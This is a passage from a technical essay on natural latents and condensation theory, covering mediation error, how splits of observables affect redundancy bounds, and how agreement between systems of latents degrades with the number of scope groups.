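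An interleaved split increases the mediation error when neighbouring observables depend on each other in ways that the latent doesn't explain. The chain of 1,001 bits from an earlier section, in which neighbours match with probability 0.55, has no hidden variable. With a constant latent, cutting the chain in the middle breaks one link and leaves a mediation error of 0.0072 bits, while separating odd from even positions breaks all 1,000 links and leaves 7.15 bits. However, interleaved blocks allow more latents to satisfy the redundancy condition than contiguous blocks do.

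Trying every split is impractical for long inputs, since 50 tokens can be divided into two groups in more than 500 trillion ways. The choice of split also depends partly on the other agent's latent. If that latent mediates between all the single tokens, it mediates at least as well between any two groups of them, so an agent that knows this can pick any split that suits its own latent. If the other agent's latent mediates only between two particular halves, the first agent's latent has to be redundant across those same halves.

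The inequality for each-one redundancy needs only two observables, so it is sometimes best to ignore most of the environment. The two observables can be any regions that determine the latent and are nearly independent given the other agent's latent. For a gas, Wentworth and Lorell suggest chunks that are not too close together. Their Markov chain example uses the initial state and the state T steps later. If some property of the state almost never changes over that time and everything else is thoroughly mixed, the property is a natural latent between the two states, and T does not appear in the bound.

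Wentworth and Lorell also add a variable Z for everything outside the two chosen regions. Λ must still make the two regions independent, and Z must give no information about Λ′ beyond what either region already gives. These conditions are plausible for the temperature of a gas, but harder to meet for a scene in which one object is visible only in a small part of the picture, since no second region then determines the object's colour.

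The units are also a choice. In *Elementary Condensation*, the openings of children's stories have structure tied to token positions, such as "once upon a time" at the start. In random 12-token windows of web text, none of the methods tested found concepts shared across positions that improved on storing the tokens separately. The post attributes this to using token positions as the units and suggests syntactic units, such as phrases and clauses, instead.

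### Many latents at once

A natural latent over two halves captures only what both halves share. Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) covers systems of latents, where each latent has a scope, the set of observables it contributes to. To answer a question about a group of observables, one reads every latent whose scope overlaps the group. As *Elementary Condensation* explains, a system scores well if one can do this for any group without reading unnecessary or repeated information.

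Suppose a coin toss chooses between animals and tools, and each of three words is then picked from two words in the chosen category. Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so answering a question about two words requires reading 4 bits. The two words have a joint entropy of only 3 bits because they share a category. If the category has its own latent whose scope is all three words, answering requires reading exactly 3 bits. By the theory's agreement theorem, any two systems with nearly perfect scores contain roughly the same information, for each scope, in their latents with that scope or a larger one.

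The inequality for pairs also shows how the error in this agreement grows with the number of groups of observables. Let Z be a latent from the first system, and suppose several groups each recover Z to within ε bits. The latents in the second system that contribute to a group determine that group, so they recover Z at least as well. Suppose also that the latents for one group are independent of those for another, given the latents they have in common, to within ε bits. Then the latents common to the first two groups recover Z to within 3ε bits. Adding a third group leaves only the latents common to all three and raises the bound to 5ε. For g groups, the bound is (2g − 1)ε.

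Eisenstat's general bound combines the same terms, the uncertainty left by each group and a conditional mutual information for each merger. It depends on the number of observables only through the number of groups needed to exclude the latents that don't belong. In the planted data with seven concepts, two groups are enough for every concept because the scopes form a tree. For example, tokens 1 and 3 share only the concept behind tokens 1–4 and the one behind all eight tokens. A larger tree of the same kind would still need two groups for each concept, so the bound would stay at 3ε.

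For other arrangements of scopes, the growth is unavoidable. Let the observables be n identical copies of the same n − 1 random bits. One system has a single latent that contains those bits and has all n observables in its scope, and this system has no error. A second system adds a parity bit to get n bits with an even number of ones, and makes each bit a latent whose scope omits a different observable. Any n − 1 of these bits determine the last, so the second system can still reconstruct every observable, and every observable still determines every latent. The only error is 1 bit per merger, because the latents are not quite independent.

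Excluding all n latents requires n groups and n − 1 mergers. No latent in the second system has a scope of all n observables, so no latents remain from which to recover the first system's latent, and the disagreement is n − 1 bits. With 1,001 observables, a mediation-like error of 1 bit again leads to a disagreement of 1,000 bits.

A 2026 version of the theory, almost perfect condensation, adds assumptions that limit such cases. It caps the number of latents, which also limits the number of mergers. It requires each latent to be recoverable from any large enough part of its scope, given the latents above it. To match latents one to one, it also requires the scopes of different latents to differ by more than a few observables, a condition the parity system violates. Without this last requirement, a latent in one system may correspond to a small set of latents in the other.

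The experiments in *Elementary Condensation* used at most a dozen tokens at a time. The number of possible scopes doubles with every token, and the post expresses doubt that its method of assigning scopes would work for much longer inputs. The experiments compared the scores of different ways of extracting concepts from small language models, but did not test whether two systems with good scores find the same concepts.
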